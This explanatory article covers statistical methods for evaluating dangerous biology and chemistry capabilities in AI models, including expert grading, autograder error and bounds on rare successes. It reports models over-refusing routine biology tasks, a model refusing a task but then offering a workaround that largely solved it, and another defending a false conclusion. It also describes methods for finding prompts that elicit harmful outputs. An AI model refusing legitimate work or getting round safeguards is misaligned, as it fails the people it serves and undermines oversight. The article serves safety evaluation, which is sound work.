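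Anthropic used a better grading design in a separate exercise, in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and the same independent experts graded all five plans, so a strict grader was strict with every team. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests the model can make up for some missing expertise, though five plans is a very small sample.

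Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because of weaknesses that experts described in words. The model rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates. These observations probably depend less on how strict an expert is than scores do, because a strict expert and a lenient one can both notice that the model keeps proposing the same design. But the experts had generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version, and this modestly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

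The comparison with Mythos 5 is also only partly reassuring, because when Anthropic released that model in June 2026, it said its judgment was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

An outside review agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised how much the decision depended on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. It called for a larger panel and for an independent assessor with access to the unpublished evidence. A larger panel would reduce the error that arises because some experts grade more harshly than others. An independent assessor could check whether the panel as a whole was using the right standard, which extra ratings can't show.

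Anthropic reached the same verdict in later system cards. It said Claude Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The passages Mowshowitz quotes about Mythos 5.2 describe two scenarios with 16 participants each, compared with nine in the crop exercise. Adding participants makes the result depend less on who took part, but it doesn't reduce the error from grader severity unless there are also more graders.

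Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. The chemistry ratings support that concern. If panels of ten experts varied as much as those ratings did, a real one-point rise in uplift would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a change of panel. Having the same experts rate both models reduces this problem, and Anthropic did this with some of its biologists.

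## When the model changes

A developer may change a model several times before release, and experts can't grade each version from scratch. Each expert grade applies to one output from one snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model with its settings and safeguards. The grade still holds for that output after the model changes, but it may be of little use for predicting what the new version writes.

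### What old grades are still good for

Before release, an evaluator may receive one snapshot of a model and then another a few days later. The two will often write similar plans, so the old grades help in planning the new evaluation, for instance by showing how much pass rates vary between tasks. They are weaker evidence about the version people will use, because the developer may still change the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the snapshot that was stated to be the representative launch candidate. Models can also change after release. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while the July version stayed in use in other products, so every grade needs a version and a date.

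A new generation of a model is likely to write quite different plans. The old grades then provide a baseline for comparison and, as described earlier, can help choose which tasks to grade. Old tasks may also have leaked into the new model's training data. To check for this, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest.

The developer can also change what surrounds the model but not the model itself. A search tool or a longer reasoning setting changes what the model writes, so the evaluator needs new outputs and new grades. If the developer adds a filter that blocks finished outputs, the evaluator can reuse the existing expert grades by running the filter on the 100 graded outputs and counting the blocked ones as fails. If the filter blocks 15 of the 20 passes, the pass rate falls from 20% to 5%, though a user might still find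 a way around the filter.

| What changed | What old expert grades can still do | What needs fresh expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | Help plan the sample | The pass rate of the new snapshot |
| New generation | Provide a baseline and help choose tasks | The pass rate and the autograder's error rates |
| New tools or reasoning settings | Show what the model could do before | The pass rate and the autograder's error rates |
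| New filter on finished outputs | Give the new pass rate | Outputs from attempts to get round the filter |
| New autograder | Measure the new autograder's error rates | Nothing, if the tested model is the same |

The last row matters because a score can change when only the autograder has changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on fixed responses and found that newer or larger judges were often no more accurate. An evaluator who upgrades the autograder should run the new one on the old outputs, which is inexpensive, and check it against the old expert grades.

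### An old correction on a new model

Suppose a new model also has a true pass rate of 20%, but its failed plans are more convincing. The autograder still flags 90% of passes, but its specificity falls from 85% to 65%, so it now flags 35% of fails:

autograder's rate = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.46

If the evaluator puts this rate into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates, the estimate is (0.46 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75, or 41%, which is twice the true rate.

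Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give a general formula for this bias:

bias = (pass rate × change in sensitivity + fail rate × fall in specificity) / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1) = (0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 0.20)/0.75 = 0.21

The bias can also reverse a ranking. If an older model had a true pass rate of 30% and the old error rates still held for it, the evaluator would report 30% for that model and 41% for the newer one, even though the newer one is worse.

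Prediction-powered inference has the same problem if the evaluator reuses the old gap between expert and automatic grades. That gap was −10 points, which gives an estimate of 36%, but the new model's gap is −26 points. The method is unbiased only when experts grade a random sample of the outputs the autograder graded. A third option is to reuse the old pass rates among flagged and unflagged outputs (60% and about 3%), which gives 29%.

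The table compares this model with a second one that really is better and on which the autograder's error rates haven't changed.

| New model | Autograder's rate | Old error rates | Old gap | Old pass rates by flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate 20%, specificity down to 65% | 46% | 41% | 36% | 29% |
| True pass rate 40%, error rates unchanged | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |

One model is twice as capable as the other, but the autograder gives them nearly the same score. No formula could tell the two models apart using only the pass-or-fail flags.

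Only the old error rates give the right answer for the second model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when the pass rate changes and the error rates don't. They consider stable error rates plausible because evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. That is a weak reason here, because the same autograder can make more mistakes on more fluent plans. Chen and colleagues, who prefer the weighted correction, leave changes in response style to future work.

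Expert grades provide some evidence that an autograder's errors vary between models. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of long answers to business questions, for which experts and an autograder both marked six models against checklists. The experts gave Mistral Large 37.8% and the autograder gave it 27.2%, a gap of 10.6 points. For Claude Fable 5 the gap was only 0.9 points. An evaluator who added Mistral Large's gap to Fable 5's autograder score would have reported 71.6% instead of the experts' 61.9%.

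Even the direction of the error is hard to guess. On the overall quality scores in *EuroExec*, the autograder overrated the best models and underrated the worst. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse on multiple-choice questions when the judge's own answers served as the answer key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, which often shared their mistakes, and underrated stronger ones. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of judge and model against true answers.

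Adjusting for the new model's success rate helps only partly. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied predictors of an AI agent's success or failure to models left out of the calibration. Correcting for each model's success rate reduced the pooled calibration gap of the failure predictions from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but some predictions for individual models were still off by more than 10 points.

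An evaluator could instead match new outputs to old ones of the same length and type and use error rates for each type, but this takes far too many grades. Ameur and colleagues simulated it with 48 types and required at least five passes and five fails in each. With 600 expert grades, only 21% of the new agents' outputs were of a type with enough old grades. Even with 4,800 grades, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when experts graded a random 12% of the new outputs.

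### How many fresh grades are enough

A drop in specificity as large as the one above is fairly easy to detect. Of 40 random outputs from the new model, experts would fail about 32. The autograder would wrongly flag about five of those at the old specificity and about 11 at the new one. If the evaluator treats nine or more wrong flags as a warning, they have an 84% chance of catching the drop and a 4% chance of a false alarm. These figures assume the old specificity is known exactly. If it was estimated from a small sample, the evaluator needs a few more grades.

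Smaller drops are harder to detect. A fall from 85% to 75% would add 11 points to the estimate, but an evaluator would need about 110 grades to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So an evaluator who finds no drop in 40 grades still can't rely on the old correction.

It is better to use the 40 grades to estimate the new pass rate directly. If the weight and gap are calculated from the new model's outputs, the weighted correction has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is large but much smaller than the 21-point bias. With 100 fresh grades, the standard error is 3.6 points, up from 3.0 for the old model because the autograder is less informative about the new one.

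Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend about 50 to 200 fresh grades per model. They used answers from one Llama model to learn how to convert a cheap judge's scores into a better judge's, then tested the conversion on four other sets of answers. It worked for a second run of the same model, a larger Llama model and a version with a different system prompt. It failed for a model told to give unhelpful, confusing answers, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models answered the same questions, so the failure came from the answers.

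The three successes are only modestly reassuring, because those models were close relatives and GPT-5, not human experts, supplied the "true" grades. The check also measures only the average error, so it can miss errors that cancel out. When a model fails the check, Landesberg and Narayan advise relearning the conversion or declining to report a score for that model, even if its rank is still clear.

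The evaluator should choose the number of fresh grades in advance. If they check the interval after every output and stop as soon as it seems decisive, they are more likely to stop on a misleading result. When Ameur and colleagues simulated recalculating ordinary intervals after every output, the true rate was inside every interval in only 54% of runs. Wider intervals designed for repeated checking solve this, but only while the model stays fixed. If the developer replaces the snapshot halfway through, the evaluator has to restart the count.

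### The same tasks and the same graders

To compare two models, the evaluator should run both on the same tasks. When every task has the same number of grades and both models have similar variances, the variance of the difference is:

variance = 2 × (between-task variance × (1 − correlation)/number of tasks + within-task variance/grades per model)

The correlation measures how much the same tasks are hard for both models. If it is 0.8 and experts grade five outputs per task from each model on the 20 invented tasks, the standard error of the difference between the models is 5.7 points for the wider family of tasks. It would be 9.1 points if each model had a separate set of 20 tasks.

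Experts should also grade both models' outputs in the same batch, shuffled and with the model names removed, so that differences in how strictly they grade largely cancel out. Arnal and colleagues did this with six models and 413 questions, and two experts graded each answer. Their quality scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, but the ten strictest and the ten most lenient graders still produced nearly the same ranking of models.

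When the researchers drew smaller samples from their data, about 100 questions, with two experts reading every answer, were typically enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. Each expert needed around five hours per question for the six answers, so comparing two models at that pace would take the experts over 300 hours in total.

The choice of tasks can also favour one model. If an evaluator keeps rewriting tasks until the old model fails them, the new model will look better partly because nobody selected the tasks to defeat it.

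### Separating a new model from new graders

Often the experts graded the old outputs months earlier, and some are no longer available. Arnal and colleagues expect this to make it steadily harder to add new models to their benchmark. The evaluator can address this problem by mixing a random set of old outputs, called a bridging set, into the new batch.

Suppose the old panel passed 20% of the old model's outputs and a new panel passes 32% of the new model's. The new panel also regrades 50 of the old outputs without knowing which ones are old. The old panel passed ten of these 50. The new panel passes 14, or 28%, made up of eight of the same ten and six others. Eight points of the 12-point rise therefore appear to come from the change of graders and four from the change of model.

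Experts changed their verdict on eight of the 50 outputs in the bridging set, which gives the 8-point shift a standard error of 5.5 points. The 50 regrades also use half of the invented budget. The evaluator can get a slightly more precise estimate from them by treating the old panel's grades like an autograder's and applying the weighted correction, since all 100 outputs have old grades and 50 have new ones.

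A bridging set measures how much the panels differ on old plans. The panels might differ by more or less on the new plans if those are longer and have subtler mistakes. Experts may also recognise old outputs by their style, so they should not be told that the batch contains any.

### When the rubric has to change

As answers become more detailed, an old rubric can stop separating good answers from bad ones. Suppose the bread rubric gives a point for stating an oven temperature, which early recipes often left out. Once every recipe includes one, the point should depend on whether the temperature suits the size of the loaf. Longer answers also contain steps that never appeared in earlier models' answers, and the old rubric has no criteria for mistakes in them.

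Scores from before and after a rubric revision are not comparable. Suppose experts passed 20% of the old model's outputs under the old rubric, and they pass 20% of the new model's under a stricter one. If the stricter rubric would pass only 12% of the old outputs, the new model's pass rate is eight percentage points higher by the same standard. The evaluator would miss this increase in a dangerous capability without regrading the old outputs under the new rubric.

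If a rubric revision only drops a criterion or changes its weight, the evaluator can recalculate the old scores from the saved marks. If it adds a criterion, someone has to reread the old outputs, though a random sample is enough to estimate the old model's pass rate under the new rubric. The evaluator can also mark the new outputs with both rubrics for one generation. If reading an output takes 40 minutes and applying each rubric takes 20, graders can mark 75 outputs with both rubrics in 100 hours, compared with 100 outputs using one. The evaluator also needs to recheck the autograder's error rates, because it is now applying different criteria.

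Eventually, revision may not be enough. SecureBio warns that tests written by experts will have no range left to measure models that outperform those experts. Its four question-and-answer tests of GPT-5.5 still had room to measure higher scores, since the model outscored essentially all the experts who had taken them but got only 52% to 65%.

### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's external biological filter switched off. It ran the question-and-answer tests only on the later snapshot. Three of its specialists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two snapshots.

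The test scores and the conversations therefore come from partly different models. A weakness that a specialist found in the earlier snapshot may have disappeared by the later one, and OpenAI could have changed the model again before release. Readers can judge how far to trust an observation if they know which snapshot it came from, as SecureBio reported for many of them.

The conversations can't produce a pass rate, because the specialists chose their questions as they went along. But the conversations are better for finding behaviour that a fixed test would miss. In one case, the later snapshot misread a paper and kept defending its false conclusion until the specialist pointed out the error. A user without the specialist's knowledge might have believed the conclusion.

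GPT-5.5 was hard to compare with the previous model, GPT-5.4, because their safeguards differed. In a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, GPT-5.4's safety classifiers were on, while GPT-5.5's were off. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests, but SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how it would behave once deployed. Testing both models with the classifiers off would have separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing its safeguards.

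### Refusals as missing data

A refusal shows that the model wouldn't answer, which is different from showing that it couldn't. Suppose a model refuses 35% of tasks and passes 60% of the rest. It has then passed 0.65 × 0.60, or 39%, of all the tasks. If it would have failed every task it refused, its capability is 39%. If it would have passed them all, its capability is 74%:

lowest possible pass rate = passes among all tasks = 39%

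highest possible pass rate = passes + refusals among all tasks = 39% + 35% = 74%

Counting refusals as fails gives 39%, and leaving them out gives 60%. Leaving them out assumes the model would do as well on the tasks it refused as on the ones it attempted, which may be wrong if the refused tasks are harder or simply sound more dangerous. If these figures came from 100 randomly chosen tasks, sampling error would widen the range to about 29% to 83%.

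The 39% estimates how often the model with these safeguards gives a workable answer to a user who asks once. To estimate capability, the developer needs the whole range, because someone might get round the safeguards.

Refusals make it hard to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. On the World Class Biology test, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16%, so its score on the full test could be anywhere from 48% to 64%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused only 4.9%, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better. On a test about human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%, so we can learn almost nothing about how it would do on the whole test from the questions it answered.

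Refusals can be common on harmless work too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Their refusal rates on routine biology tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as tasks with a concealed hazard, so a refusal is a poor guide to whether a task was hazardous.

The evaluator should also read the rest of any output that contains a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that solved much of the original problem. On one task for AI agents, its output included a refusal in every run but still earned marks. SecureBio reported scores with and without such runs. Leaving them out discards evidence of capability, so it is better to grade the content and treat an output as missing only if it makes no real attempt. If ten of the 35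 refusals in the example contained a workable plan, the range would narrow from 39–74% to 49–74%.

Running a task again can help when the model refuses only some of the time. Experts may also be able to set limits on the model's pass rate for the refused tasks. If they are confident that it would pass between 40% and 80% of them, the range in the original example shrinks to 53–67%, though this narrower range is only as reliable as their judgment.

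The most direct remedy is to test a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio asks developers for snapshots without safety filters or safety training, as well as snapshots close to the released configuration. But a snapshot without safety training may be better or worse at biology than one with it. The evaluator can check by comparing the two versions on the tasks that both answer.

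## Rare successes and ruling a capability out

The invented model passes one output in five, so 100 grades are almost certain to include some passes. On the hardest dangerous tasks, experts might grade 100 outputs and pass none. The model could still have a small chance of success, which can be dangerous if users can try many times.

### No passes in 100 grades

If the true pass rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent outputs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 outputs and a rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. A rate much above 3% would therefore make a record without passes quite unlikely. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

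upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If none of 100 graded attempts passes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 3.0%. At that rate, a user who tries once will probably fail, but one who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 grades without a pass, or seven and a half weeks of one expert's time. Even then, a user with 50 attempts could have up to a 39% chance of at least one pass. To get that chance below 5%, the evaluator would have to rule out a rate of about 0.1%, which takes more than 2,900 grades without a pass.

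These figures assume that the outputs are independent. Suppose the 100 grades cover five outputs on each of 20 tasks, and the model either always passes a task or never does. The evaluator then has only 20 independent results, and the model might be able to do up to 14% of the tasks in the wider family.

Grading mistakes weaken the result further. If an expert recognises only 80% of real passes, the 3.0% bound applies only to the passes the expert would recognise, and the bound on real passes rises to 3.7%. Experts can also pass outputs that failed. If an expert does this for 2% of failed outputs, a model that can't do the task at all will still get about two passes in 100 grades, and at least one 87% of the time.

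The evaluator can have a second expert check each pass, which removes nearly all the false alarms if the two experts make independent mistakes. But if each recognises 80% of real passes, together they confirm only 64%. With no confirmed passes in 100 outputs, the bound is 4.6%.

### Why the best output is probably overrated

An evaluator looking for rare successes will naturally pick the output with the highest score. That output is probably good, but the grader probably scored it too generously.

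Suppose the true quality of 100 outputs averages 4 points out of 10, and true quality and grading errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a bell curve, the highest grade will be about 7.5 on average, but the output that received it will have a true quality of only about 5.8 on average. A second expert who grades that output without seeing the first score will give it 5.8 on average. The evaluator should report the second grade alone, because averaging the two would keep half of the first grade's error.

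Pass-or-fail grades have the same problem. If 1% of outputs deserve to pass and the expert has the error rates above, only 29% of the outputs the expert passes deserve it. If a second, independent expert also passes an output, the probability that it deserves to pass rises to 94%.

### Could the user tell which attempt worked?

The chance of at least one pass matters less if the user can't tell which attempt worked. In hacking, the user can often see at once whether an attempt got in. But a laboratory plan might take weeks to try, and if it failed, a novice might not know whether the cause was the plan or their own technique.

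A user who picks one of the 50 plans at random has a 3% chance of success. If the user first screened the plans with a tool as accurate as the invented autograder, trying one flagged plan would give a 16% chance, and trying three would give about 40%. An evaluator who reports the chance of at least one pass in 50 attempts should therefore also say how the user would recognise a passing plan. Without that, the figure is an upper limit on the risk from 50 attempts.

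### Breaking the task into milestones

Phuong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed two ways in 2024 to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. The first, the milestone method, splits a task into steps that the model must complete in order. The evaluator runs the model several times on each step, starting from a state in which someone has already completed the previous ones, and multiplies the success rates:

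P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *k*, given step *k* − 1)

Suppose a task has two steps and the model completes each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 1% of the time. With 100 attempts at the whole task, an evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and the standard error is 1.0 percentage points. With 100 attempts at each step, the standard error falls to 0.4 percentage points, and the evaluator can also see which step is harder.

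In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten AI agent tasks, most of them adapted from GAIA. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each step. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every step in the right order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks.

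But a dangerous user cares only about the final result. When the researchers counted every run that reached the right final answer, the method consistently underestimated the success rate, and its intervals missed the true rate on seven of the ten tasks. In a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, the estimate was 39% and the true rate was 79%. The agent could reach the right answer by skipping steps, doing them in another order or finding a different route. In one calculation, for instance, it worked in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour.

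A model can also complete each step of a task separately and still fail the whole task. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 354 mathematics problems. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved each tested step at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given a list of the steps and their answers. Removing suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. These shares don't apply to mathematics in general, because the researchers chose problems that one of the models could solve in pieces but not as a whole.

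In one case, a model solved both of the steps tested in eight out of eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times, even when given both answers. The researchers had not tested the last step, which combines the results. A milestone evaluation of a laboratory plan should therefore include a step for fitting the parts together, or it could overestimate the success rate.

### When every milestone fails

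If the model never completes one of the steps, the product of the success rates is zero, so the evaluator again needs an upper bound. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues calculated that a single complete run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked how many attempts a user could make with the same model before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on what a failure costs. With *B* attempts at individual steps and a small success probability *p* at each of *k* steps, the approximate chance of completing the task is:

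*B* × *p*ᵏ if each failure sends the user back to the start

(*B* × *p*)ᵏ/*k*! if the user keeps every step already completed

At 97.5% confidence, the record of no successes covers 169 attempts in the first case, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. It covers only ten in the second case, where a user keeps their progress and needs just four successes in any number of attempts. After ten failures at each milestone, the probability of success could still be as high as about 8.8% per step.

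Someone who revises a written plan may well keep the parts that already work if they can tell which those are, and in that case the lower figure is safer to use. Both figures also assume that the success probability at a step never exceeds the one measured in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail if the agent improves with practice, or if some hidden factor makes all of a user's attempts succeed or fail together.

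### Counting how much an expert has to help

When the model never completes a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use their second method, expert best-of-N. The model writes *N* possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. An expert reads down the list and chooses the first action that would make progress. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until the model completes the task.

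The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. The method converts choosing the *i*-th action into log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of information, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). The estimated chance of completing the task without help is the product over all steps:

P(task) = 1/(*i*₁(*i*₁ + 1)) × 1/(*i*₂(*i*₂ + 1)) × …

If the expert chooses the first, third and first actions, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

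Even the first action on the list counts as only a 50% chance, so a model that gets ten easy steps right every time would receive an estimate of one in 1,024. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the estimates showed little relation to the true success rates and were too low on every task. In one very simple task, the agent had to keep doubling a number. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%.

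A better factor would be the share of the *N* actions that make progress, which is close to 1 for an easy step. But the expert would then have to read all *N* actions at every step instead of stopping at the first good one. Expert best-of-N is useful for finding out whether a model can reach a dangerous result with help, but much less useful for estimating how often it would get there alone.

### Extrapolating from the most successful prompts

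Users also phrase the same request in many ways, and a few phrasings may work far better than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how well the best of many thousands of prompts will work from a test of only a few hundred. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single output shows the dangerous behaviour. Then they convert each probability *p* into a score:

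score = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls roughly in a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score above *s*) = *a* × *s* + *b*

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for *s*:

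*s* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Suppose the best prompt in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. If *p* is the best prompt's success rate, this tenfold increase in prompts divides −log *p* by 1.5. If every further tenfold increase does the same, the best prompt in 10,000 should work about 4.6% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 13%.

To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the success probability of the most successful prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

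Those tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any outputs. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. The average error was about 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

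A keyword is very different from a workable plan. Having experts grade 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 hours, at an hour per output. An autograder could grade them instead, but at 85% specificity it would give even a useless prompt an elicitation probability of about 15%, which would hide the rare successes the method is meant to find. The forecasts also rely on future prompts resembling the tested ones, but a determined attacker will look for more effective prompts.

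### Making rare outputs more common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful output by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = average of (probability under original model / probability under altered model), counting harmless outputs as zero

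This is the same idea as weighting graded outputs by their chance of selection. If the altered model writes a certain harmful output 100 times as often as the original, each instance of that output counts as one hundredth of an output.

The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and roughly matched its results. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. If this worked for laboratory plans, an altered model might pass 10% of the time where the original passes 0.1%. Experts grading 100 plans would then see about ten passes from the altered model, but probably none from the original.

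However, the evaluator needs access to the model's weights, so the developer would have to run the test or cooperate closely. The method is also harder to apply to long plans than to the single answers that Angell and colleagues studied, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply over thousands of words. A few outputs could then be weighted so heavily that they dominate the estimate. The researchers also relied on automatic judges, whose mistakes matter most when true successes are rare.

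They also found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So if experts find no passes in 100 outputs from one wording of a task, the 3% bound applies only to that wording.

### Failing to show danger is different from showing safety

If experts fail all ten outputs they grade, the grades provide no evidence that the model has reached the earlier threshold of a 25% pass rate. But the upper bound on the pass rate is 26%, so there isn't enough evidence to say that it hasn't.

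When there are few grades, the outcome therefore depends heavily on what the developer has to prove. If it adds safeguards only after showing that the rate is above 25%, the model will nearly always pass a small evaluation, so the developer has a reason to keep evaluations small. Requiring the developer to show that the rate is below 25% instead gives it a reason to pay for more grades. This is the right default here, as in Feng and colleagues' threshold test, though it will sometimes delay a harmless model.

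An evaluator can choose the number of grades by putting a cost on each mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true pass rate is 1%, which is acceptable, and a 20% chance that it is 5%, which is dangerous. A false alarm costs as much as 1,000 hours of expert time, a missed danger costs as much as 20,000 hours, and each grade takes an hour. The expected cost in hours is:

0.2 × 20,000 × chance of a miss + 0.8 × 1,000 × chance of a false alarm + number of grades

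For each number of grades, the table uses the alarm level with the lowest expected cost.

| Grades | Passes that raise the alarm | Chance of missing a 5% rate | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Expected cost (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 or more | 7.7% | 39% | 674 |
| 100 | 2 or more | 3.7% | 26% | 460 |
| 220 | 5 or more | 1.3% | 7.2% | 331 |
| 400 | 10 or more | 0.4% | 0.8% | 423 |

About 220 grades is best here, because extra grades beyond that cost more than the mistakes they prevent. If the evaluator can afford only 100, they should raise the alarm at two passes. If missing a danger were ten times as bad, they should raise it at one pass.

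Nobody knows these costs precisely, and a real pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. But a developer that releases a model after 50 grades is still assuming something about the costs, and writing that assumption down gives others something specific to dispute.

### Checking the grades as they come in

Stopping as soon as the grades seem decisive makes a misleading result more likely. Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a pass rate of 3%. The usual 95% upper bound falls just below 3% with no passes in 99 grades, one in 157, or two in 208. The evaluator therefore stops at 99 grades if there have been no passes, continues to 157 if there has been one, and continues to 208 if there has been a second by the 157th grade.

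If the evaluator had chosen just one of the three rules in advance, the risk of wrongly clearing a model with a true rate of exactly 3% would be at most 5%. Applying all three in turn raises that risk to 9.3% because the model has more chances to be cleared, and adding more checks would raise it further.

The evaluator could divide the 5% risk among the planned looks at the grades instead of fixing the number of grades beforehand. With the risk split equally among three looks, clearing the model at the first look would take 135 grades without a pass instead of 99.

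An evaluator who wants to check the results after every grade can use the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To rule out a 5% pass rate, the evaluator can divide the probability of the grades so far under a 1% pass rate by their probability under a 5% pass rate. Each fail multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, and each pass multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. The evaluator clears the model when the ratio reaches 20. If the model's true pass rate is 5% or more, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks.

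This takes 73 grades if there are no passes, and each pass adds 40 more. A fixed sample with no passes would need 59, so being able to check the results at any time requires 14 extra grades. The experts still have to grade the outputs in random order, because starting with the easiest tasks or the most promising plans would distort the ratio.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can check a claim that a model lacks a capability only if the developer explains how it reached that claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. They should give the average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. For human-graded tests, they should also give the details described earlier about the graders and their agreement.

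Developers should also say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. A registered sample size and stopping rule would let readers check whether the evaluator stopped because the results so far were convenient. STREAM also recommends reporting how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

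Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. They picked reports that were already among the most detailed. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results describe earlier practice and are weak evidence about compliance. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three researchers discussed the scores and invited the companies to comment.

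| Model report | Criteria at least partly met in its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI gave fewer details about its long-form biology questions, at least partly meeting 8 of 22 criteria, even though graders have more room to disagree about long answers. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one developer's report. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the model was prompted, or specific conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

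Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it had used a version with one correct option per question. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which a model has to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the difference.

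Some later reports are more specific. Anthropic, for example, set a benchmark for its virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview. The first version of STREAM doesn't cover trials with human participants, but the same questions about graders, agreement and uncertainty apply to those trials.
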